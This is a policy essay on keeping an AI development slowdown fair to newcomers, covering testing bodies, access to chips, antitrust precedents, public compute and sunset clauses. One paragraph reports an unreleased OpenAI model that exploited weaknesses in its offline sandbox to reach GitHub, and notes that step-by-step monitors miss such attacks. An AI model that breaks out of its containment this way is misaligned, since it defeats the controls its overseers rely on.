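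FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires public representatives on its board to outnumber industry ones. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom held senior government AI posts, warn that this may not be enough, because public representatives can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The three would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means. Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations.

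Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if necessary. This would be the most dangerous power to give a board on which incumbents vote. It would be safer for the body to report its test results to a public agency, which would decide, using criteria set by Congress, whether to impose a slowdown.

### Evaluators inside companies and independent auditors

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. He compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank does not choose its supervisor, whereas Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so it could stop inviting evaluators in. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators too.

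Nguyen and colleagues report that, as of July, companies gave evaluators access to models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator who depends on the company for the next invitation has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements lasting several years that tie funding to access, including access to models the company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

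Independent auditors have a similar problem if the company they audit selects and pays them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards body's rules, along with a clear path from voluntary rules to mandatory ones. The September accord also requires an outside auditor, but an outside auditor is not necessarily independent. A public agency could assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a common fund.

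How companies pay into that fund affects competition. A flat fee would burden the smallest developers most, as other fixed costs do. With a charge based on revenue, a start-up without sales would pay nothing. But the largest companies would then provide most of the money, so the law should prevent them from gaining extra votes or cutting off funds after a bad result.

### Test slots and trade secrets

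Even if safety tests are free, a small developer is at a disadvantage if it cannot get its model tested. Suppose evaluators can test four models a month, and three incumbents each submit two a month. The backlog grows by two models a month, so after six months it reaches 12. A newcomer must then wait three months for its test to begin, with nothing to sell in the meantime. Limiting each company to one test a month would prevent this backlog and leave a slot for the newcomer. But it would delay tests of the incumbents' other models, so training more evaluators would be better if enough suitable people exist.

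Evaluators also learn valuable secrets. An evaluator working inside a start-up may see the one training method that lets it compete, and then take a job with an incumbent. The law could bar evaluators from joining a rival for a year or two, although this would make them harder to recruit. Evaluators should report a model's results and faults to the standards body without describing how the company built it, unless the method itself creates the danger.

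Even the date of a test is useful to competitors. If developers submit models 30 days before release, a rival with a seat on the board could learn of a launch a month early and bring forward its own. Board members from industry should therefore see general findings, not individual submissions. A body that sees every leading company's unreleased models would also attract foreign spies, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so it would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

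Secrecy also disadvantages new entrants. According to Felstead, the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies share safety information, discloses very little about how the sharing works. If incumbents share knowledge about passing safety tests only with each other, newcomers may fail because they lack information they could have used safely. A standards body should publish such knowledge by default and withhold only what would help attackers or reveal a company's methods.

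### The case for incumbents' expertise

Excluding the leading developers from the tests would be a serious mistake, because much of the knowledge about frontier models exists only inside those companies. Nguyen and colleagues want standards free of industry money, but they say the scarcest resource is people who can test these models. Felstead argues that companies testing together can also find faults that each would miss alone.

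Outsiders who write safety tests might overlook dangers that emerge only over a long task. Kahn reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, told to post its results on the website GitHub, spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the restricted environment that kept it offline. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long tasks. The company concluded that monitors must follow an agent's behaviour across a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. An outside committee without access to the model could easily have written a test that checked each step separately and passed the model.

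Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model at a single point in time. This suits models that change constantly, but it favors incumbents, which already have the staff and paperwork. A performance test gives newcomers more freedom in how they comply, but it protects the public only if it measures the right danger. While tests remain unreliable, regulators may have to require some processes and accept that this makes it harder for new companies to enter.

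Incumbents can contribute their expertise without controlling the result. In *Allied Tube*, the Court accepted that companies could present scientific evidence to a neutral standards body, but objected to them packing it with voters who shared their interests. An AI testing body could take evidence from developers and borrow their engineers to build testing tools, while its own staff write and apply the final test. Those staff will need good salaries and the prospect of a long career, or many will leave for the companies they examine. Until the body has enough staff, it will probably need to borrow testers from incumbents too. A start-up should be able to refuse a tester who works for a direct rival.

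## Guaranteeing rivals access to computing power and models

A start-up with permission to train and a method that would pass every safety test can still fail because it cannot get enough chips. The companies that own the chips may be its competitors, or may have promised those chips to its competitors for years ahead. An access guarantee legally requires the owner of an input, such as computing power, to supply rivals on fair terms.

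Access to chips matters more during a slowdown. Under a cap set at the leader's level, a follower can catch up while the leader waits, but only if the follower has chips to train on. The leader needs fewer chips for training during that time, but it may keep all the chips it has reserved, either to serve customers or to stop a rival from getting them.

Entrants may also need leading developers' models as research assistants, but those developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model to build a competing one.

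### Who controls the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The data do not cover every chip, and a chip's owner is not always its user. Google's chips, for example, serve Google DeepMind, the rest of Google and Google's cloud customers.

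OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Both reportedly want to own more. An access guarantee open to every developer would therefore help these two leading developers as well as their smaller rivals. Because they can pay more than a start-up, they might well take most of the chips.

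Some cloud companies own shares in the AI developers that rent computing power from them. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, in which OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, some of it to be paid later. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it and competes with it. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that such partnerships gave cloud companies a share of developers' revenue and some rights of consultation and control, and required developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

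However, incumbents do not use all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. This makes it hard to argue that entrants cannot find compute. But a frontier training run needs many chips in one place, with fast connections between them, for months at a time. Small batches of chips in different data centres are a poor substitute, and the public figures do not show how many large clusters an entrant could rent.

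### What antitrust law can require

American antitrust law generally lets a company refuse to serve a rival. The main exception that entrants might use is the essential facilities doctrine, which lower courts trace to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railroads had bought control of the bridges and the ferry that carried trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis, so other railroads could not get through the city without using them. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit any other railroad as a co-owner on reasonable terms and to serve non-members on equal terms, or face dissolution.

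A federal appeals court set out the usual test in *MCI Communications v. AT&T* (1983). The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused access, and that it could have provided access.

A start-up that sued a cloud company would probably fail this test at the start, because no cloud company has a monopoly. Five companies own most of the chips, and they compete for customers. The St. Louis railroads, by contrast, owned their bridges jointly. The start-up's case would be much closer to that one if the cloud companies agreed with each other not to serve entrants.

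The essential facilities doctrine is also in doubt. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon gave its competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim. It said it had never recognised the doctrine, and declined to adopt or reject it. It warned that forced sharing can discourage investment, make judges act as central planners and help competitors collude.

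The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already required Verizon to share its network with competitors. Regulators were enforcing that duty and had made Verizon pay its competitors $10 million, so the Court saw little reason for antitrust law to add anything. *Trinko* therefore limits the duties that judges may create, but Congress can still write an access guarantee into a slowdown law.

Courts have more freedom to order sharing once a company has broken the law, because they can make it part of the remedy. A court did this in the case against Google's search monopoly. The other main precedent, AT&T's 1956 agreement to license its patents, settled an antitrust lawsuit without a ruling that the company had broken the law.

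### How the 1956 decree opened Bell's patents

AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephone service and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. It also owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. In a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of most other businesses and to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

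*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by counting later inventions that built on Bell's patents. It compared these with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other owners, which the decree did not affect. This helps separate the decree's effect from a general rise in invention during the 1950s. The study's 2017 version found that follow-on invention rose 17%, and that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

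The increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications. The decree let Bell's telephone companies keep buying from Western Electric, so other telephone equipment makers had hardly anyone to sell to, even with free patents. Makers of other electronic products had customers and could use the patents.

For AI, this suggests that a licence helps an entrant only if the incumbents don't also control the other things the entrant needs. A start-up that gets a leading developer's methods for free gains little if it can't rent the chips to use them.

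### What Google must share with its search rivals

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to supply three things to "Qualified Competitors":

- facts about every web page in its search index, such as the address, a spam score and when Google last visited it;
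- data from users' searches that Google used to build two of its ranking systems, at least twice during the judgment's term;
- search results and text advertisements, under five-year licences.

Google must supply the data at marginal cost, the extra cost of providing them. It must supply results and advertisements on terms at least as good as its other customers get. It does not have to hand over algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

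The judgment is also meant to stop rivals from simply reselling Google's results. In the first year a rival may use those results for at most 40% of its American queries, and the limit falls over five years as the rival builds its own search engine. Recipients may use the shared data only to serve users through search engines, search advertising and AI products, and cannot pass it on without permission. They cannot train large language models on the search results, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

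To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete. It must reapply every year. The government called the yearly renewal red tape and thought audits would be enough. Mehta sided with Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), because an audit finds misuse only after it has happened. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew easily. A remedy against one incumbent can therefore strengthen another, so an AI law meant to help newcomers has to make that explicit in its definition of who qualifies.

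A committee of five experts supervises all this at Google's expense. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can interview Google's staff and inspect its source code, but the government decides who qualifies and enforces the judgment. Members cannot work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards.

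Progress has been slow. Limits on Google's contracts took effect on 3 February 2026, but the committee's first three members did not start full work until 30 March. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gave late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 as the earliest that rivals would receive data, more than six years after the government filed the lawsuit in October 2020. Google contributed to the delay. On 2 April the government forwarded the committee's request to interview a Google security expert, and a month later Google had still not named one.

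The parties also disputed whether Google could read its rivals' business plans. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) lets Google request the material behind a decision to certify a competitor only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the material to evaluate the decision. Judge Mehta will himself decide any dispute about disclosing the business plan. A start-up that asks Google for chips would also risk exposing its plans, since the request would reveal when it intends to train and at what scale.

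Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its position fairly, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argues that the sharing duties conflict with *Trinko* and extend to AI markets on which the court never ruled. Mehta answers that chatbots increasingly do the job of a search engine, so Google could repeat its illegal conduct there. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December.

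Europe reached a similar result by regulation in July, when the EU ordered Google to share search data with rivals (SiliconANGLE, *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals*, 2026). Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). Recipients must pass external audits from January 2027. DuckDuckGo has asked who will check the cost and filtering figures that Google reports about itself (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026). This matters because an owner that calculates its own costs can set a "cost-based" price almost as high as it likes.

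### Five access rules for AI

Congress could adapt these precedents in several ways. The table gives one workable version of each.

| Rule | Price | Priority in a shortage | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment by cloud companies | Published prices, with discounts only for real savings | The same percentage cut for every order | An agency that hears complaints |
| Reserved capacity for newcomers | Full cost plus a fixed return | Qualified newcomers, by lottery if too many apply | An agency that sets the price and audits costs |
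| Limits on exclusive contracts | Market price | Contract holders, but unused chips return to the market | An agency that receives a copy of every large contract |
| Separate cloud and model businesses | Market price | The cloud company decides, but has no model of its own to favour | The agency or court that approves the split |
| Licences for safety methods | Free, or the cost of handing them over | None needed, since everyone can use a method at once | The safety testing body |

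**Equal treatment** works better for priority than for price. Suppose a cloud company has a million chips. Its own AI laboratory wants 700,000, a partner wants 400,000 and a newcomer wants 100,000. If the company serves its laboratory first and its partner second, the newcomer gets nothing. If it must cut every order by the same proportion, a sixth, the newcomer gets about 83,000. Customers would have to pay for whatever they order, because otherwise they would inflate their orders.

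Requiring an equal price for everyone protects rivals much less when the cloud company owns the laboratory. If Google doubled the price of a chip from $2 to $4 an hour for everybody, DeepMind's higher bill would be income for another part of Google, while a newcomer renting 10,000 chips all year would pay $350 million instead of $175 million. The agency would have to compare Google's prices with those of cloud companies that have no frontier model.

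**Reserved capacity** deals with price directly, but the Google judgment's formula would not work for it. Google keeps its search data when it gives a rival a copy, whereas a chip can do only one job at a time. Suppose a chip costs $44,000, including its share of the building, and lasts five years, which comes to about $1 an hour. Power and upkeep add a marginal cost of 40 cents an hour. An owner who could charge only the marginal cost would lose $1 an hour and stop building, so the regulated price has to be $1.40 plus a return on the investment. If the market price is much higher, the law must also forbid newcomers from reselling their hours.

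A fairly small reserve of chips could support a serious competitor. Setting aside 5% of the five largest owners' chips would provide about 3.6% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. That is roughly a quarter to a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Split among ten start-ups, the reserve would probably be too small for any of them to reach the frontier. A newcomer's entitlement could shrink each year, like the limit on Google's search results, to give the newcomer a reason to find its own supply. Governments could also build capacity themselves.

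**Limits on exclusive contracts** need more care in computing than in search. Google had offered to let its partners leave multi-year agreements once a year, but the government feared it would discourage them from leaving, for instance by raising its payments every year. Mehta therefore made the agreements end after one year. A one-year limit could reduce data centre construction, because data centres cost billions of dollars and lenders like to see customers committed for many years. A newcomer may want a long contract too. It would be better to ban promises not to serve a rival, and to make customers release chips they have reserved but do not use.

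A ban on all payments between cloud companies and developers would probably go too far. Mehta rejected a broad ban on Google's payments partly because smaller browser developers depend on them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Young AI companies similarly depend on investment from cloud companies.

**Separation** removes the motive to favour an in-house laboratory, so officials would have less to police afterwards. The Bell study gives it some support, since free patents did not help in the one industry where Bell stayed intact. But American judges are reluctant to break companies up. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had found that Google illegally monopolised advertising technology, also declined to order a sale. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges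 let Google keep the tools it uses against competitors. The Department of Justice (2026) viewed the advertising ruling more favourably, because it requires Google to integrate its products closely with its rivals' products.

No court has found that the cloud companies broke the law by favouring their own models, so separation would need an act of Congress. It would also take years, and a slowdown might be over by then. A quicker, partial remedy would keep the businesses under one owner but give them separate managers and forbid the cloud staff from telling the laboratory what its rivals are doing.

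**Licences for safety methods** have the strongest case, because a method that makes one company's models safer usually does the same for another's. The 1956 terms are a good starting point. Existing methods would be free, and later ones would carry a reasonable fee so that companies still have a reason to invent them. A public fund could pay the fee for small developers. A patent describes the invention, but much of what AI developers know about safety is in unpublished code and their employees' heads, so a useful licence would have to include documentation and some help from engineers.

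Some safety methods also make models more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research but turned the models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. The testing body would have to review each method before incumbents shared it, and could delay those that mainly add capability.

A cloud company might refuse a customer on safety grounds, either sincerely or as a pretext. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. Such an agency could judge whether the danger is real and, if it is not, order the company to serve the customer. With separate agencies, a start-up could spend months being sent from one to another. The drawback is that companies could concentrate their lobbying on a single agency.

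### Whether access would speed up the race

The main objection to access guarantees is that they speed up invention, which a slowdown is meant to reduce. Access to Bell's patents, for example, produced 17% more follow-on invention. If newcomers get chips, models and methods, more companies will reach the frontier sooner, and incumbents may speed up in response. In Gan's model, companies race harder as their number grows.

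How much guaranteed access speeds up AI development depends on the limit in force. If everyone obeys a freeze on frontier training, access does not speed up development at the frontier. Under a capability cap, access helps newcomers reach the cap faster, but they cannot pass it. Access becomes a problem when the cap rises, because more companies are then ready to advance at once.

Access speeds up capability research most directly when a rule limits each company's research to a share of its chips. With the 15% limit that Larsen and Dean proposed, a newcomer that rents another 100,000 chips may use 15,000 more for capability research. The industry's total stays the same if those chips come from a rival developer, whose allowance falls by 15,000, but it rises if they come from a bank or a hospital. A law could avoid this increase by filling the reserve only with chips that frontier developers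 own or have booked.

Refusing access also has risks. A start-up that cannot rent chips may buy them, perhaps abroad, where inspectors see less of what it does. If it rents under a guarantee instead, its supplier can measure its use and cut it off.

### Whether anyone could check how newcomers use it

Supporters can reply that the law only needs to guarantee access for work below the cap, or for safety research. The Google judgment similarly limits how shared data can be used, and enforces the limit through licences and audits.

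A ceiling on the size of a training run is fairly easy to check, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer has and for how long. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips can do no more than 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is below the 10^26 threshold in California's law. Nobody has to read the customer's code to check this. But a customer could combine chips from several suppliers, so one agency would have to add up the totals. A customer could also start from a strong open-weight model or copy an incumbent's, and so exceed a cap on capability with very little compute, which is why checking capability requires testing the finished model.

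A restriction to safety research is much harder to check, because a training run that teaches a model to be honest can look the same from outside as one that teaches it to be a better programmer. Requiring newcomers to publish what they learn would help, as it would for incumbents.

Even perfect inspection of the guaranteed chips would not stop a company from using the guarantee to expand its capability research, because it could reassign its other chips. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 chips and uses 2,000 for safety research and 8,000 for capability research. It receives another 2,000 for safety research only, moves its existing safety work onto them and puts the 2,000 chips this frees into capability research. The start-up has complied with the law, but it does the same amount of safety research as before and 25% more capability research.

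Inspectors therefore have to look at everything the company does. The practical solution is to make access conditional on accepting the same embedded evaluators and limits as incumbents, with the evaluators in place before the chips arrive. Mehta's reason for rejecting audits alone applies even more strongly here, since nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. If evaluators cannot tell safety research from capability research at a start-up with 200 employees, they will not be able to do so at Google either, and the limits on incumbents will also be unenforceable.

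## Publicly owned computing power

A government that doesn't want to make companies share their chips can buy its own. Public compute is computing power that a government owns or funds and allocates by public criteria, usually free of charge. Most existing programmes aim to help science and national industry, and they weren't designed for a slowdown.

### What it could do in a slowdown

Public compute could help research continue outside the leading companies. A university group or a small firm can't outbid a developer with billions in revenue for computing power. If such groups stop working on AI, fewer people will be able to start competing companies when the slowdown ends.

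Publicly owned computing power could also support safety work that companies neglect because their competitors would share the benefits. Suppose a study costs $30 million and would save each of three developers $20 million. No company would pay for it alone, although together the three would save $60 million.

Finally, publicly owned computing power could let government test models on its own computers. Testers who work on a developer's computers can run only the tests the developer has spare capacity for, and the developer may see what they are looking for. Public chips solve these problems only if the developer hands over the model itself. A machine that stores frontier models would also need far better security than one that hundreds of academics share.

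### The United States and California

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a National Science Foundation (NSF) pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, as GovExec (2026) reported. NAIRR gives researchers time on existing university and government machines, along with donations from more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

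CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the pilot's capacity at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. The pilot has 29,000 graphics chips, so most of them must be much weaker than an H100. Texas Tech University's slides, *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), list only 1,360 chips of the H100 generation.

In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations center in San Diego (Bruch, 2026). That money pays for running the programme and cannot be used to buy chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million programme will initially support ten regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

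California's CalCompute is still a plan. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* set up a consortium to design a public cloud, preferably one housed within the University of California, and requires a report by 1 January 2027 on its cost, possible funding, governance and rules of use. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project, notes that CalCompute takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

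### The United Kingdom

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, a smaller one in Cambridge with 1,024 Intel chips. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030 and expand AIRR twentyfold. A third machine, Zenith, and a cloud service are on the way, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* (2026).

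The *AI open access call* (2026) from UKRI, the public research funder, offered 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity. Each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Applicants review up to five proposals from a pool that doesn't include their own, so they can't improve their ranking by scoring others harshly. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and use a partial lottery to choose among the good ones.

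### The European Union

EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, oversees 19 "AI factories" that offer free support to start-ups and small companies. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has 23,536 Nvidia chips of the type used in Isambard-AI, according to *Power & grid demand*, which draws on Epoch AI's data.

The planned "gigafactories" are much larger. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU wants up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. About €10 billion would come from public budgets and €20 billion from investors, but governments had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened in July.

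The gigafactories would be only partly public. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), industry-led consortia would build and operate them, and governments would buy computing time as an "anchor customer". Governments could therefore reserve for newcomers only the hours they had paid for, unless the contracts gave them more control.

### Comparison with one private data centre

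The largest AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its peak performance equals that of 1,475,000 H100 chips.

AIRR has about 5,700 H100 equivalents, or 0.4% of 1,475,000. Nearly all of them are in Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips and performs over 21 × 10^18 low-precision operations a second, according to McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods in *Isambard-AI*. That is about 3.9 × 10^15 per chip. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker, gives 3.96 × 10^15 for an H100, so each Isambard chip counts as about one H100. Dawn adds roughly 250 H100 equivalents.

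The gigafactories will use newer chips. Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as 278,000 H100 equivalents, or about 2.5 each, so 100,000 similar chips would equal about 250,000 H100s.

| System | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| JUPITER | 23,500 | 1.6% |
| UK AIRR | 5,700 | 0.4% |
| NAIRR pilot | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| CalCompute | None yet | 0% |
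| UK target for 2030 | 106,000 | 7% |
| One EU gigafactory, if built | 250,000 | 17% |

These figures are rough, but the gaps between them are too large for any plausible correction to close. Epoch AI warns that the unit is not well defined, and the NAIRR estimate required converting many kinds of chips into it.

### What that scale allows

Public machines are already big enough for a lot of testing. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. A thousand H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could process more than 20 billion tokens a day, enough for 2,000 long agent tests of 10 million tokens each. This would use less than a fifth of AIRR.

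They can also support safety research on open-weight models and the training of small models, but not the training of a frontier model. If Isambard-AI spent 90 days on a single training run, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, the run would total 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than half the threshold in California's law, and real training runs are considerably less efficient. The largest award in the UK call, 1.4 million chip-hours, allows at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

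Requiring companies to set aside compute for safety research would provide far more than these programmes can. If the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum applied to Colossus 2 alone, it would reserve about 369,000 H100 equivalents, roughly 65 times AIRR's total. The advantage of public compute is independence, since its users can study questions that a developer would rather avoid.

That advantage depends on what the government chooses to fund. NAIRR's first 35 projects included work on the safety and security of language models, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. AI safety is not among the six priorities in the 2026 UK call, which include fusion, medicine and quantum technology. A slowdown law that relied on public compute for safety work would have to reserve a share of it for that purpose.

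One clause in the UK call could be useful for testing. Officials may pause other users' access to make room for urgent national needs, so they could free part of the machine to test a worrying model.

### Who gets the time

NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators, in every US state, in its first two and a half years. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that the most research-intensive universities had about 71% of users and three quarters of computing time on national machines from 2014 to 2023. Those universities have more researchers who need large computers, so the figures don't prove that the committees allocating time were biased. NAIRR began after that period and may have spread time more widely.

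Even less is known about results. NSF's public figures mostly cover the number of projects and users, and there seems to be no independent study of any of these programmes that compares recipients with similar applicants who were turned down. The UK's partial lottery would make such a study fairly easy, because it picks some recipients at random.

Committees can decide quickly. In its guidance for applicants, NAIRR has promised a decision by the end of the following month on requests that arrive by the 15th. Disclosure and cost are bigger problems for a start-up than delay. Under the UK's peer review, other applicants, who may include competitors, read its proposal. A small company must also cover at least 30% of a project's cost for industrial research, or 55% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product.

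Some rules favour established companies. In February the EU offered computing time to one project that would train a frontier model. It required a private company to lead the project and applicants to have already built models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge*. Requiring experience makes failure less likely, but it excludes new companies with good ideas. Germany's innovation agency takes more risk on newcomers. In July it chose ten teams to spend two years on new approaches, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026).

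If a slowdown limits the compute each company may use for capability research, free hours on public computers should count towards the limit. Otherwise, a start-up could move its restricted research onto the government's chips.

### The same suppliers, and a slow queue

Public ownership does little to reduce dependence on the companies that supply everyone else. AIRR's partners include AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. In July the UK also offered small firms up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with private cloud companies, and gave them one week to apply. NAIRR relies partly on donations, including a million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park. Colossus 2 could supply that much computing in about 41 minutes.

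The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, pressed officials to protect European independence when choosing the winners in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). Its members would gain if officials favored European companies, but the concern is reasonable because a supplier may also have a stake in a leading developer.

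Governments also buy slowly. EuroHPC planned to open the gigafactory tender no earlier than February 2026, and opened it on 30 July with a November deadline. Officials moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that they have since extended it to 4 February 2027 for one group of projects, so that member states can finish their budgets, and to 30 December for the other.

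The winning gigafactories should start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so perhaps in August 2028. The largest private data centre has doubled in capacity every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest would have nearly 12 million H100 equivalents by then. A gigafactory would have about 2% of that capacity, compared with 17% of the capacity of today's largest data centre. A slowdown that also discouraged private construction would make public machines more useful, because they would go out of date more slowly.

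### A public developer at the frontier

Some people want government to go beyond lending chips and build frontier models itself, or pay for an organisation that does. The EU is trying a modest version of this. Its February competition was for a model that would outperform the state of the art. The European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, whose model will be openly available.

The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. If that capacity is 50,000 H100 equivalents, about twice JUPITER's, EUROPA gets up to 1,250. Colossus 2 could do that year's work in under eight hours. EUROPA may well produce a useful model, but with this allocation it is very unlikely to overtake the leaders.

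A serious attempt would cost far more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August, when it was smaller than it is now. The UK's £2 billion for all public compute to 2030 is less than a tenth of that.

The argument for funding a public developer is that it would not need profits. It could stop when its own tests went badly, publish its safety methods and give customers an alternative to the incumbents. It would also keep people in public service who know how frontier models work, and a testing agency badly needs such people.

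The argument against publicly owned computing power is that it adds another competitor to the race. In Gan's model, adding a fourth competitor means that a company will accept a month's delay only for a 10.6% reduction in danger, up from 8.3%. A government may also have its own reasons to race, such as military advantage or national pride, and it is harder to stop than a company because it writes the rules.

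The two sides disagree partly about how an open public model would affect the commercial prize. About 9.6 percentage points of that 10.6% come from competition for the prize. If a free public model halved the prize's value, the total would fall to about 5.8%, lower than with three private companies. Adding a competitor could then slow the race. But the public developer would have to match the leaders to do this, and releasing a frontier model for free would also make it available to people who would misuse it.

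A capability cap greatly strengthens the case for a public developer, because the developer could catch up without advancing the frontier, and customers would gain a supplier that incumbents could not buy. Without any binding limit, the public money would probably do more good if spent on testing and safety research.

The government would also need to separate its developer from its regulators. An agency that owned a model could delay a rival's test or set the cap just above its own product. The public developer should face the same limits, evaluators and tests as private ones, and the agency overseeing it should have no stake in its success.

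## Setting the end date and the terms of renewal

A slowdown that is fair to newcomers in its first year can still entrench incumbents if it lasts ten years. In the earlier example, a twelve-month freeze made customers wait fifteen months for a second supplier, and each additional year of the freeze would add a year to that wait. The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because companies can lobby for renewal and stockpile resources for when the rule ends.

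### A date, a condition or both

Nobody can dispute whether a fixed date has arrived, but it may arrive long before or long after researchers solve the safety problem. A safety condition ties the end of the slowdown to the reason for it. A law could, for example, lift the limit once evaluators can reliably catch a model that hides its abilities. Companies and officials would then argue about whether evaluators could do this, and the slowdown would continue indefinitely if they never could.

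A law can also combine an end date with a condition that developers must meet. If the slowdown ends when either is reached, it cannot continue past the date, but it may end while models are still dangerous. If it ends only after both are reached, it can last indefinitely.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, describe two ways to write a conditional sunset. Under permissive renewal, a favourable review allows the legislature to renew the law, but the legislature must still vote to do so. Under mandatory renewal, a favourable review keeps the law in force automatically. For a slowdown, mandatory renewal would give the reviewers great power, so incumbents would lobby them instead of Congress.

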